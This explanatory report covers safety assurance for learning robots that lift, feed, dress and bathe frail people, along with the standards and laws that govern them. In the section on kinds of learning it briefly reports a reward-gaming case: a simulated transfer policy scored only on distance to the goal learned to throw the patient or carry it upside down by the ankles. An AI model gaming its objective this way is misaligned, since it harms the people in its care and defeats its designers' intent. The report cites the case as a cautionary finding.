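# Safety assurance for learning robots that physically assist elderly and ill people

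## What these robots do, how they learn, and what counts as evidence of safety

A physical assistance robot's job includes deliberate contact with a person's body, such as lifting someone out of bed, bringing food to their mouth, pulling a sleeve over their arm or steadying them as they walk. Its users are mostly old, ill or disabled. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the wider term service robot for any robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, and its standard ISO 13482 covers some of these. Feeding arms and powered leg braces are already on sale, but the more ambitious machines remain in laboratories. Interest in physical assistance robots follows the ageing of the population. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that nearly a quarter of the world's people will be 65 or older by 2100, and more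 than 35% in countries such as Japan.

Many of these robots now learn, so engineers no longer program every movement. Instead, they train a policy, the rule that determines what the robot does next from what it senses, on simulated practice or recordings of people doing the task. Some policies keep changing after delivery. Safety assurance means producing and checking grounds for confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low. It was developed for machines that don't change once built and users who can step back, and neither assumption holds for a learning robot holding a frail person.

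### The tasks and their typical harms

Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023) screened 1,981 papers for their review of the field, *Physically Assistive Robots*, and kept 87 that included a user study. Research concentrated on navigation, feeding and picking things up. Dressing and bathing received little attention relative to the number of people who need help with them.

Moving a patient between bed and chair is the heaviest job, and the main danger is dropping them. In its guidance *Patient Lifts*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributes head injuries, fractures and deaths to falls from conventional lifts, which hold the patient in a sling under a boom. The FDA also tabulates problem reports on these lifts, of which 480 involve a fall and 180 a broken bone. A humanoid robot would use its arms instead of a sling. Miller and colleagues had a humanoid called AIREC lift a 15 kg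 medical mannequin from a hospital bed and set it down in a wheelchair with nobody intervening. AIREC can carry about 35 kg at most, so almost any adult is still too heavy for it.

A feeding robot needs little strength, but the user can choke or be cut by the utensil. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes an arm that spears pre-cut food with a fork and carries it to the user's mouth. Five people with motor impairments and one disabled member of the research team each ate a meal with it outside the laboratory, and the team member then used it at home for five days.

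The typical injury in dressing is a strained joint. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) analysed a two-armed robot that helps people into jackets, gowns and shoes. They drew a flow chart of the task and asked what would happen at each step if the robot skipped it, did something the step didn't call for, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They used a second method to analyse mistakes by the user. In total they found 146 hazards, 105 involving the robot and 41 involving the user. The worst injury class on their scale was a strain, a sprain or incapacity, and the causes they list include pulling on someone who loses balance or gets tangled in the garment.

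Bathing moves a cloth or sponge over bare, wet skin, so the likely harms are abrasions and skin tears, in which fragile skin splits or peels away from the tissue under it. Handling alone can tear skin, and 18 of the FDA's lift reports involve skin tears. Some bathing research, such as *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026), takes the robot's motions from people, but a stroke that feels gentle to a healthy volunteer may be too firm for skin forty years older.

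Robots that support walking and standing are meant to prevent falls, but their users can still fall. Designs range from powered walkers to CHIRON, a ceiling-mounted prototype for frail older adults featured in the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*. Robots that strap onto the limbs can also strain the joints, and Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021) explain one way this happens in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*. The axis of a human knee shifts as the knee bends, while the robot's knee is usually a plain hinge with a fixed axis. The two become misaligned at every step, which puts load on the skin and the joint.

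Fetching is less risky. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, rate robots that deliver medicines or disinfect rooms as a minimal safety risk because they seldom touch anyone. People could still collide with these robots or trip over them in corridors already full of walkers and wheelchairs.

### When touch is the task

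Factories have protected people from dangerous robots mostly by keeping the two apart with fences and minimum separation distances, and by making robots slow down near people and stop on unexpected contact. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) accept that such measures remain essential in industry, but point out that a robot that only avoids people may halt or back away so often that it does nothing useful. In care, avoiding people can make the task impossible, since a robot cannot feed someone if it must keep the fork ten centimetres from their face. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues (2021) found no standard that gave guidance on tasks where contact is a key feature, and they asked for safe continuous contact to become a performance requirement instead of a hazard to avoid.

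The emergency stop has a similar problem. The dressing analysis warns that an arm that freezes with a sleeve half over a shoulder, or while someone leans on it for balance, may injure the person it should protect. Safety through distance also depends on a user who can keep away from the robot. Industrial rules rely on trained workers, who pull a hand back when it touches a robot. Pagliarani and colleagues include the capacity to recoil among the factors that decide how bad an injury is, and a paralysed person in a wheelchair may have none. How the robot moves also matters more for these users. Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023) note in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* that jerky motion can be uncomfortable or hazardous for people with conditions such as spinal cord injury.

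If the robot must touch, the natural substitute for distance is a limit on force. Pagliarani and colleagues write the requirement as a margin:

$$\rho_F(t) = 1 - \frac{F_c(t)}{F_c^{\max}}$$

Here $F_c(t)$ is the contact force at time $t$ and $F_c^{\max}$ is the largest force allowable in that context. The margin is positive when the force is below the limit, zero at the limit and negative above it. With a limit of 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, a touch of 0.4 newtons leaves a margin of 0.6. An engineer can measure $F_c(t)$ on a test bench, but $F_c^{\max}$ depends on the person's body, and Bessler and colleagues name the lack of acceptable limits for force on skin and joints as one of the main gaps in their field. A force limit also doesn't cover every hazard, since a person can choke or fall without the robot pressing too hard.

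### Four kinds of learning

A robot can respond to different people without learning anything from them. In Miller and colleagues' simulations, a single policy handled bodies from 11 to 33 kg. The robot sensed each body and moved accordingly, but the policy stayed the same. Learning changes the policy or the information available to it, and safety depends a good deal on when that happens and who can check the result.

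The simplest arrangement is a policy that its makers train before sale and then freeze. AIREC's transfer policy was of this type. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out movements in simulation and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. They then replayed the resulting movements on the real robot without correcting them along the way. The movements a policy learns depend heavily on how the score is defined. When a comparison policy's score for transport depended only on distance to the goal, some training runs ended with the robot throwing the simulated patient, and in one it carried the patient upside down by the ankles. Because a frozen policy does not change after it is assessed, the assessors' findings still describe it. But the person it assists may change, for example by losing weight or developing a tremor, and the training data may not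 have included anyone similar. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in existing datasets.

Other robots tune themselves to one user on site. The feeding arm chooses among seven ways of moving the fork. For each movement, it uses a simple linear model to estimate from a camera image of the bite how likely the movement is to pick up the food, and it revises these estimates as the meal goes on. It also gives some preference to movements it has tried too rarely to judge. The dressing project's requirements went further and included learning dressing motions during operation. CHIRON's developers have so far built models that recognise the different ways two people rise from a chair.

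Tuning changes the robot that assessors examined, and it does so differently in each household, so after a month nobody may have tested the version in a given home. How serious this is depends on what the robot can change through learning. The feeding arm adjusts how the fork enters the food, but not the force limit near the face. A dressing robot that relearns how to pull a sleeve is changing the hazardous movement itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want personalisation to be transparent and reversible, with controls to pause, review or reset it. A reset would at least restore a version that had been tested.

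A manufacturer can also pool data from every robot it has sold, retrain the policy and send the new version to the whole fleet, replacing the assessed policy everywhere at once. Unlike a policy tuned in the home, the new version is a single fixed policy that the maker can test before release. Pooling may also be the best hope of filling the gap in the data, because the pool would finally include frail people. But a flaw that testing misses reaches every user on the same day, including users for whom the old version worked well, and an update may interact badly with what each robot had already learned about its owner.

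The last kind changes the robot's behavior in the moment through a stored memory or an instruction, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Wu and colleagues built a system of this kind, in which a language model uses the task, the user's stated preferences and a map of the scene to write rules for the occasion, such as not blocking the user's view of the television. The robot may relax these soft rules, but a mathematical filter enforces hard limits, which the researchers fixed beforehand, on every movement. One such limit keeps the robot a set distance from any person while it cuts with a knife.

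A robot's behavior toward a person depends on its model's memory and instructions as well as the weights, so it can change even when the weights stay the same. An assessment of the weights alone is therefore incomplete. Fixed limits help only with the harms they cover. In the researchers' example of feeding someone in front of the television, a speed limit is one of the soft rules, so it can vary from meal to meal even though speed directly affects the risk of injury.

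On-site learning here means any change to a robot's learned behaviour made after delivery, using data gathered where the robot works. It includes both tuning and stored memories.

### The safety terms, applied to a feeding robot

Harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a fork moving towards a face. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is, so a fork that brushes the lip at every meal may pose less risk than one that reaches an eye once in several years.

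A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise risk. The main one in the feeding arm is its force limit. The arm abandons a movement if the measured force passes 1 newton on the way to the face, or 4 newtons elsewhere, with a higher limit for spearing food. The arm also has a runtime monitor, a separate component that monitors the robot in use and overrides or halts it when it nears a stated limit. Nanavati and colleagues call this monitor a watchdog. Sixty times a second it checks, among other things, that the force sensor and the emergency button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If half a second passes without confirmation that the checks have passed, the arm stops. At ten centimetres a second, a fork travels five centimetres in that time, so the speed near the mouth matters, and the user can adjust it.

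A safe state is one that the robot can enter after a fault without causing harm. For a feeding arm, stopping is usually safe. But if a robot stops while moving a person from bed to wheelchair, it leaves them hanging in its arms, so the designers need another safe state, such as slowly lowering the person to the nearest surface.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Pagliarani and colleagues ask that any safety claim specify its users, task, environment and permitted kinds of contact. The following sample rests on the feeding arm's published features, but it is an illustration and not a document that its builders issued:

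- Claim: the risk of injury to the face or mouth is acceptably low for a seated adult who swallows safely, can lean towards the fork and can press the stop button, eating pre-cut food at home.
- Argument: the arm stops within reach of the mouth and lets the person take the bite; it breaks off above 1 newton near the face; it halts if the watchdog falls silent; and its learning cannot alter any of these limits.
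- Evidence: bench measurements of contact force and stopping distance, tests that disconnect a sensor in mid-movement, and records of meals eaten by people who fit the claim.

The first line of the argument matters most because it limits which users the claim covers. A stroke that weakens swallowing puts the user outside the claim, even though the robot behaves exactly as before. So does dementia, if the user no longer understands what the button is for. The last clause needs separate evidence that the learning software cannot change the limits. The record of meals covered a little over 15 hours of feeding when the arm's builders described it, far too short a time to reveal a harm that occurs once in ten thousand meals.

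### Kinds of evidence

Bessler and colleagues report that developers of rehabilitation robots commonly judge safety by counting adverse events, meaning any harm to a participant or patient during use or a trial, whether or not the device caused it. The count is direct evidence about real patients, but developers can collect it only once patients are using the robot. Earlier evidence often comes from people other than the intended users. In the 2023 review by Nanavati and colleagues, half of the papers had no disabled participants, and some researchers simulated disability with blindfolds, braces or deliberate falls.

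Other grounds for confidence come from standards and law, measurements of the human body, formal proofs and safety cases, laboratory experiments, trials with patients and in homes, incident records, research on consent, and tests of robots run by foundation models (large models trained on broad data and applied to many tasks). For each, the question is whether it holds for a particular frail person and a particular robot after that robot has changed.

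## What standards and law require

A standard is a technical document that makers may choose to follow, while a law binds them. EU product laws set broad safety duties, and the European Commission lists standards that match them. If a maker follows a listed standard, the authorities assume that its product meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. The European version of ISO 13482 has been listed under EU machinery law since 2014. For most machines, the maker also assesses the product and signs the declaration without an outside body. The CE mark that a care robot needs for sale in the EU therefore usually records the maker's own judgement, and its value as evidence of safety depends a good deal on what the standard requires the maker to check.

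### ISO 13482:2014

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers three types of robot. A mobile servant robot travels around and handles objects, for instance to bring someone a drink. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens a person's own movements, and a person carrier robot transports people. Intended users can be of any age or capability. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a consumer brochure from Britain's standards body, lists tasks such robots might help with, including getting out of bed, getting in and out of the bath and getting dressed.

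The standard's categories cover most of what a physical assistance robot does, but some robots don't fit neatly into one category. A feeding arm clamped to a wheelchair handles objects like a servant robot but doesn't travel by itself, and it touches its user like an assistant robot. The standard also excludes medical devices, so it doesn't cover some robots that do these same tasks.

For each hazard, the maker must take measures in a fixed order, starting with inherently safe design. For a feeding arm, this could mean weak motors and a blunt, flexible fork. Protective measures then deal with the remaining risk through safety functions such as a force limit. Information for users is the last resort, for example a warning that the arm is unsuitable for someone who has trouble swallowing.

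The order makes sense for any machine, since a weak motor protects people even when the software crashes, and a warning protects only those who read and follow it. It matters more for a robot that learns, because a weak motor stays weak whatever the policy learns, and a force limit holds as long as learning cannot change it. A warning describes the robot as it was at the time of writing, and is the measure least likely to work for a user with dementia.

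The standard is weakest on impact data. In the summary of the 2014 edition, ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on impacts, such as pain or injury limits, existed at the time. A manufacturer could follow every clause and still have to decide for itself how hard a robot may bump into an elderly person.

Two non-binding technical reports help manufacturers apply the standard. ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods, and according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *ISO/TC 299/WG 2*, the manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to choose the tests and their parameters. That assessment may also lead to tests that are not in the report. ISO/TR 23482-2 gives ISO's guidance on the close contact that the standard introduced, with extra help for manufacturers with little experience of assessing risk.

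### The second edition

ISO put a draft new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), to a vote between August and November 2024. The draft widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or wearable. It gives wearable robots their own chapter, with clauses on joint injury from assistance that exceeds a person's range of motion and on hazards while putting the device on or taking it off. It also adds clauses on data protection and cyber security. The cyber security clauses include the management of access privileges, which matters for learning robots because anyone who can send a robot a new policy can change how it touches people.

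The draft drops the clauses on person carrier robots and contains no requirements for transporting people. It is unclear whether AIREC's transfers from bed to wheelchair would count as transport. ISO has also planned a separate standard on requirements common to service and industrial robots, but it excludes lifting and transporting people. The maker of a lifting robot could turn to ISO 10535, which contains tests for patient hoists, but a hoist has a sling and a human operator. Guidance could therefore be least specific for lifting and carrying people, the task in which falls are most serious.

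Clause 4.12, on autonomous decisions and actions, takes up about one page of a document of some 120 pages. It follows the usual order of safe design, safeguards and information for users, then covers verification and validation (checking that the measures are present and that they work). Its counterpart in the 2014 edition lets designers lower the risk from a wrong decision by making the decision more reliable or by limiting the effect when it is wrong. Limiting the effect is more practical for a learned policy, because a designer can show on a test bench that an arm breaks off its movement at 1 newton, but showing that the policy will recognise a cough as a reason to wait is far harder. No clause is devoted to learning after delivery.

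Several of the draft's definitions leave the crucial judgement to the manufacturer. Allowed contact is whatever contact the manufacturer permits. A hazardous force is one that creates an unacceptable risk, but the definition gives no number. A low-power wearable robot is one that its user can overpower, which depends on the user's strength. A leg brace that a healthy test engineer can easily hold back may be too strong for someone recovering from a stroke, and a person who can overpower it at first may be too weak to do so months later.

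A footnote addresses the users more directly. It attaches to two older standards that the draft draws on, ISO 13855 and ISO 15534, and it requires makers who use their quantitative data to consider whether the data suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". ISO 15534 supplies body measurements. ISO 13855 tells designers how far from a danger a sensor must detect an approaching person:

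$$S = K \times T + C$$

Here $S$ is the minimum distance, $K$ the speed at which the person approaches, $T$ the time the machine needs to stop and $C$ an allowance for how far a body part can reach before the sensor responds. The usual value of $K$ for a walking adult is 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes half a second to stop, the sensor must detect the person at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. The formula describes someone walking towards a machine, but an unsteady person may instead topple onto it from beside it. The generous margin that the formula seems to leave for frail people, many of whom walk at half the usual speed, does not account for such falls. The footnote requires the maker to consider them but provides no better data.

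Each edition exempts robots manufactured before its publication. Taken literally, the second edition's exemption would still cover a robot built before that edition comes out even if its maker replaced the whole learned policy two years later.

The new edition of ISO 13482 reached the final draft stage in July 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still described it as a draft in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. However, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) and *Physical AI* (2026), two research papers from the autumn, both cite the 2014 edition. That edition was probably still current at the start of December 2026, only weeks before new EU machinery rules were due to take effect.

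### How reliable a force limit must be

A force limit does not protect people if the force sensor has failed unnoticed. ISO 13482 therefore relies on ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* explains that the level represents how often a function fails dangerously, meaning it leaves people unprotected. The ranges are as follows.

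| Performance level | Average chance of a dangerous failure in one hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in a hundred million to 1 in ten million |

To find the level a function needs, the designer imagines the robot without it and makes three judgements. Take the force limit on a feeding arm that uses a metal fork:

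- Severity: without the limit, the fork could injure an eye or the back of the throat. Such an injury may be permanent, so the designer chooses "serious" over "slight".
- Exposure: the fork comes to the face about once a minute during a meal. ISO 13849-1 recommends the higher of its two classes when exposure happens more than once in fifteen minutes.
- Avoidance: a user who can turn their head away, or press a stop button in time, may escape the fork.

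Serious injury, frequent exposure and a realistic chance of escape lead to level d. If the user is paralysed from the neck down and can't turn away, the required level for the same arm and fork rises to e. A maker who intends to sell to both users must design to level e.

Design can also lower the required level. With a soft silicone spoon, the worst injury might be a bruised lip, which counts as slight, so the required level falls to b for a user who can turn away and to c for one who can't. But a knock that only bruises a healthy forearm can tear a very old person's skin, and if the tear becomes a chronic wound, the injury is hard to classify as slight.

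The draft second edition calls for similar judgements about severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance. It also contains a binding annex on the performance of safety functions.

Level d is very safe for hardware. A feeding arm that runs three hours a day runs for about 1,100 hours a year. At the highest failure rate in level d's range, the chance that the arm's force limit fails dangerously within the year is around 0.1%. Across 10,000 such arms, that is about 11 failures a year, or about one at the lowest rate. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because the arm would also have to push too hard while the limit wasn't working.

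Engineers estimate the failure rate of a safety function largely from the known rates at which its parts, such as sensors, relays and processors, wear out or break down, and from how well the system detects its own faults. These estimates do not cover how often a learned policy misjudges a situation. When a feeding robot's policy mistakes a grimace for an open mouth, no part has broken, and the policy would make the same mistake on new hardware. How often this happens depends on whom the robot feeds and how they behave, so engineers cannot estimate it from component data.

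Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. Spread over 24 hours, that is about four an hour, whereas performance level d permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Most of the mistakes would be harmless, such as dropping a pea, so comparing the two rates directly overstates the danger. But the performance level on the robot's certificate doesn't measure what share of its mistakes are harmful. Testing could hardly settle the matter either, because a maker would need about three million hours of use without a harmful misjudgement to show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in a million hours.

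A safety function can still limit the harm a misjudgement causes. If the policy aims the fork at a cheek, the force limit stops the arm, but it does not prevent the policy from offering meat to someone who is still coughing on the last piece.

The separation no longer holds when the safety function is itself learned. Suppose a camera system locates the face, and the force limit drops from 4 newtons to 1 only near the face. The face detector is then part of the safety function, and its mistakes count as failures of protection even when no component is faulty. Keeping learned parts out of safety functions avoids this but limits the robot to simpler protection.

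### The medical boundary

Whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on its maker's stated purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a listed medical purpose, such as treating disease or alleviating or compensating for an injury or disability. US law also bases the classification on intended use, such as treating a disease or affecting a function of the body.

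HAL, a powered suit from the Japanese company Cyberdyne, has been certified both as a personal care robot and as a medical device. It detects the faint electrical signals that muscles produce at the skin and moves the leg joints to match. In 2013, a version for support in daily living was certified against the draft of ISO 13482, and a version for treating patients received a CE mark as a medical device. Both versions strap motors to the wearer's legs and could overextend a knee, but they fell under different rules because they were intended for different uses.

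On the medical side, the technical standard is IEC 80601-2-78, which covers robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation when a patient's movement is impaired. Personal care robots fall under ISO 13482 instead. IEC 80601-2-78 also uses the medical-equipment concept of essential performance, a function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a robot that holds a patient above the floor, continuing to hold the patient is essential performance, and the maker has to show that the robot can still do this after a fault.

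Makers must usually provide more evidence if a robot is classed as a medical device. In the EU, they must carry out a clinical evaluation, keep collecting data after sale and report serious incidents. But outside assessment isn't always required. The maker of a device in the EU's lowest risk class can generally declare for itself that the device meets the requirements. In the US, the FDA puts many eating and dressing aids in its lowest risk class as "daily activity assist devices", which makers can sell without submitting them for review. A robotic version could lose that exemption if it works by a fundamentally different technology. Powered exoskeletons for people with paralysed or weakened legs are in the FDA's middle risk class, and makers must submit evidence before selling them.

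In a care home, the same robot arm might feed a man with a spinal cord injury, which compensates for a disability, and then a woman who is simply tired and slow at meals. The draft of ISO 13482 allows for some overlap, since it covers robots with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. Even so, a maker who would find clinical evidence expensive has a reason to describe the robot as a comfort product, and its users' frailty does not by itself change the robot's category.

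### What a robot may learn after approval

Lawmakers in Europe and the US have now written provisions for products that change after approval. Both follow much the same principle, that a maker may let its product change if the maker described the change beforehand.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the EU, a care robot that isn't a medical device generally comes under machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The directive did not mention machine learning, but the regulation sets several conditions for "self-evolving behaviour".

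The maker's risk assessment must fix the limits of the safety functions and cover hazards that could arise from the way the maker intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes the machine's learning phase. A machine that evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Software that performs safety functions must keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year.

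EU law requires an outside assessment for only some machinery. According to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, this includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the outside body examines only those systems. Manufacturers assess nearly all other machinery themselves.

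This means the feeding arm could go on learning as it does now. A dressing robot that relearns how to pull a sleeve is a harder case. For a frail person, its pulling policy is the part that most needs outside assessment, but the rule on such assessment may never apply to it because the policy doesn't perform a safety function. The maker would have to write and check its own document foreseeing every way the pull on a stiff shoulder might change as the robot learns.

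The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition, and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. It could be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep changing after delivery, or broadly enough to include a face detector that its makers trained once and then froze, because training produced its behaviour. A maker of a frozen safety component must know which reading applies to determine whether it needs an outside assessor.

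A change to a machine already in use counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, requires new protective measures, and was not foreseen or planned by the maker. Learning that the maker planned for does not count, however extensive it is. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the maker's legal duties. If a care home has a contractor retrain its robots for a new task, for example, the contractor could take on those duties.

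#### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety component was due to fall under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, those duties now begin on 2 August 2028.

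Besides the delay, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of an annex to the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to concern about overlap between the two laws. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, this excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI. The main requirements are to go into the Machinery Regulation instead, so a maker should need only one conformity assessment.

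The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that makers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act until specific AI standards for machinery are available. Until any such standards appear, makers must assess risk against current technical standards, and should take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For a dressing robot, that would include research on dressing injuries that no standard yet incorporates.

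The AI Act still matters for medical robots, because the Omnibus moved only machinery. Under the Act, a learned system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

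So a rehabilitation robot could adapt its support to each patient's stride if the file the assessors saw described that adaptation and its limits. But it couldn't start supporting people on stairs just because it had gathered enough data to try. The Act also requires makers to reduce the risk that a learning system's own biased outputs feed into its later training. This could easily happen with a walking robot. If it gives a cautious patient a lot of support, the patient pushes less, and the robot may treat the weaker push as a sign that the patient needs more support.

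Device law also applies, both before and after 2028. When an outside body has approved a device, the maker must get that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance.

#### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 to approve a device together with a plan for changing it. The FDA calls such a plan a predetermined change control plan, and published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The plan must describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

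For a powered leg brace, the description might allow the software to shift the timing of its push within each step by up to a tenth of a second. The protocol would state what data the software may use, what tests a new version must pass and how to return to the old version if it fails. The assessment would weigh a more natural gait against the risk of a push at the wrong moment. (The figures are an illustration and do not come from an actual plan.)

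The guidance allows changes made automatically or by staff, and they can be identical for every device or differ between sites or patients. On-site learning is therefore possible in principle, but the protocol is hard to write. If 5,000 braces each adapt to their own wearer, there are 5,000 versions, and the protocol needs a test that each brace can run by itself at home. Narrow bounds make this manageable, because the maker can test the extremes beforehand and let the brace adapt between them.

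A plan is also available only to makers who submit a device to the FDA for review. This excludes makers of simple eating aids that are exempt from review and makers of robots that aren't medical devices.

#### The three sets of rules compared

| Rules | Robots covered | Learning permitted on site | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Care robots that are not medical devices | Changes foreseen in the risk assessment, within the defined task and movement space; no hazardous change to settings or safety limits | An assessor, only where a self-evolving system performs a safety function |
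| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for these products | Learned medical devices, or their safety components, that need outside assessment | Changes that the maker set and documented at the first assessment | An assessor, who sees the planned changes at the start |
| FDA change control plans, available now | Devices that need a marketing submission | Changes in the authorised plan that pass its tests and keep the intended use | The FDA, when it authorises the plan |

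A planned change is not necessarily a safe one. "The robot adapts its movements to the user" and "the robot may vary its pulling speed between two and five centimetres a second" both describe planned changes, but only the second is specific enough for an assessor to test. The rules on modification also don't apply when the user changes, even if the user's bones have thinned and a pull that was once safe is now too rough.

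Liability law fills part of the gap. A new EU directive on defective products counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If a robot learns a harmful behaviour, its maker will therefore find it harder to argue that the robot was not defective when it left the factory. The directive may well encourage makers to set narrower bounds, but it provides compensation only after an injury.

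### What the critics find missing

Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar at Leiden University, and colleagues have criticised the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 in work largely about exoskeletons. They find its categories unclear, so developers struggle to tell which requirements apply to their robots. They also object that it takes too little account of differences in users' age, sex, build and health, and that committees revise such standards without enough evidence from tests of real robots.

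The draft second edition answers some of these objections better than others. It is reorganised around general requirements, with a separate chapter for wearable robots, which should help developers who couldn't place a product among the three old types. Its footnote about elderly people and children identifies the problem of user diversity but leaves the maker to solve it. The draft also keeps the medical boundary, which is probably the most confusing category.

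In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision. He argues that the standard identifies hazards but sets no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for those that arise from the interaction between a robot and a person. The robot changes what the person does, and the person's response changes what the robot perceives and does next. A robot could therefore keep every output within its limits and still be unsafe with a particular user. For example, someone who learns to lean on a robot during dressing creates a fall hazard that did not exist on the first day.

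Lee also asks who decides which behaviour is normal: "Whose gait sets the baseline?" He argues that older adults, often the main intended users, have no systematic representation in the working groups that write the standard. This complaint is fair because the standard relies heavily on judgement. Engineers can calculate stopping distances without help, but they may not know that a person with Parkinson's disease can freeze halfway through standing up, or how it feels to be pulled by a machine when that happens.

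Some of his criticism goes too far. The draft sets binding performance requirements for safety functions, and most of its clauses on hazards include a part on verification and validation. ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods, although it lets the maker choose among them. ISO isn't responsible for enforcement, since standards get their force from laws and contracts. But he is right about contact, because the draft's annexes contain example evaluation methods for boarding lifts and braking distance but none for touching a person.

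The standards bodies have reasons for leaving methods open. The draft's introduction explains that hazards vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people install and use it, so protective measures can vary too, and a risk assessment determines what each application needs. For example, a feeding arm can break off at 1 newton, but a robot that lifts a 15 kg mannequin must push up with about 150 newtons just to hold it. One limit for both would either forbid lifting or allow a fork to do serious damage. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a company that takes part in ISO's work on balancing robots, makes a similar case for standards that set the safety outcome and let makers choose how to reach it. Detailed methods also go out of date quickly, and a standard that takes twelve years to revise would keep their mistakes in place for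 that long.

The case for letting makers choose their own tests is strongest where they know a lot about their users. An industrial company can choose sensibly because it has decades of data on healthy adult workers. Makers of care robots have no such data on frail people, and if free to choose, they may test on young volunteers or a standard dummy because those are available. *Physical AI* notes, in discussing kitchen robots, that its kind of hazard assessment needs measurable limits and that completing the task does not show that a robot is safe. A standards committee could leave the choice of method open and still require makers to publish which tests they ran, on what kinds of bodies, and with what results. Care homes could then use this evidence to compare robots, which a declaration of conformity doesn't let them do.

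## Measurements of what a frail body can bear

A manufacturer that has to choose its own force limit will probably look first at ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists the greatest force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body, from the forehead to the calf. ISO (2016) states that the specification doesn't apply to robots outside industry, although its principles can be useful there. Makers of care robots may still want to use its limits.

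Most of these limits mark the onset of pain. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) explains that the specification uses pain rather than injury because nobody has accurate data on mild injuries, and researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to get them. Pain normally starts at a lower load than injury, so staying below the pain threshold should prevent injury, although in a frail person injury may start at a lower load than pain.

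### How researchers find the threshold

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, described in *Pain threshold map* by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance. Researchers held a volunteer in position and pushed a 14 mm wide square plunger with rounded edges against one of 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second, and the volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became painful. About 100 people provided some 9,000 usable measurements.

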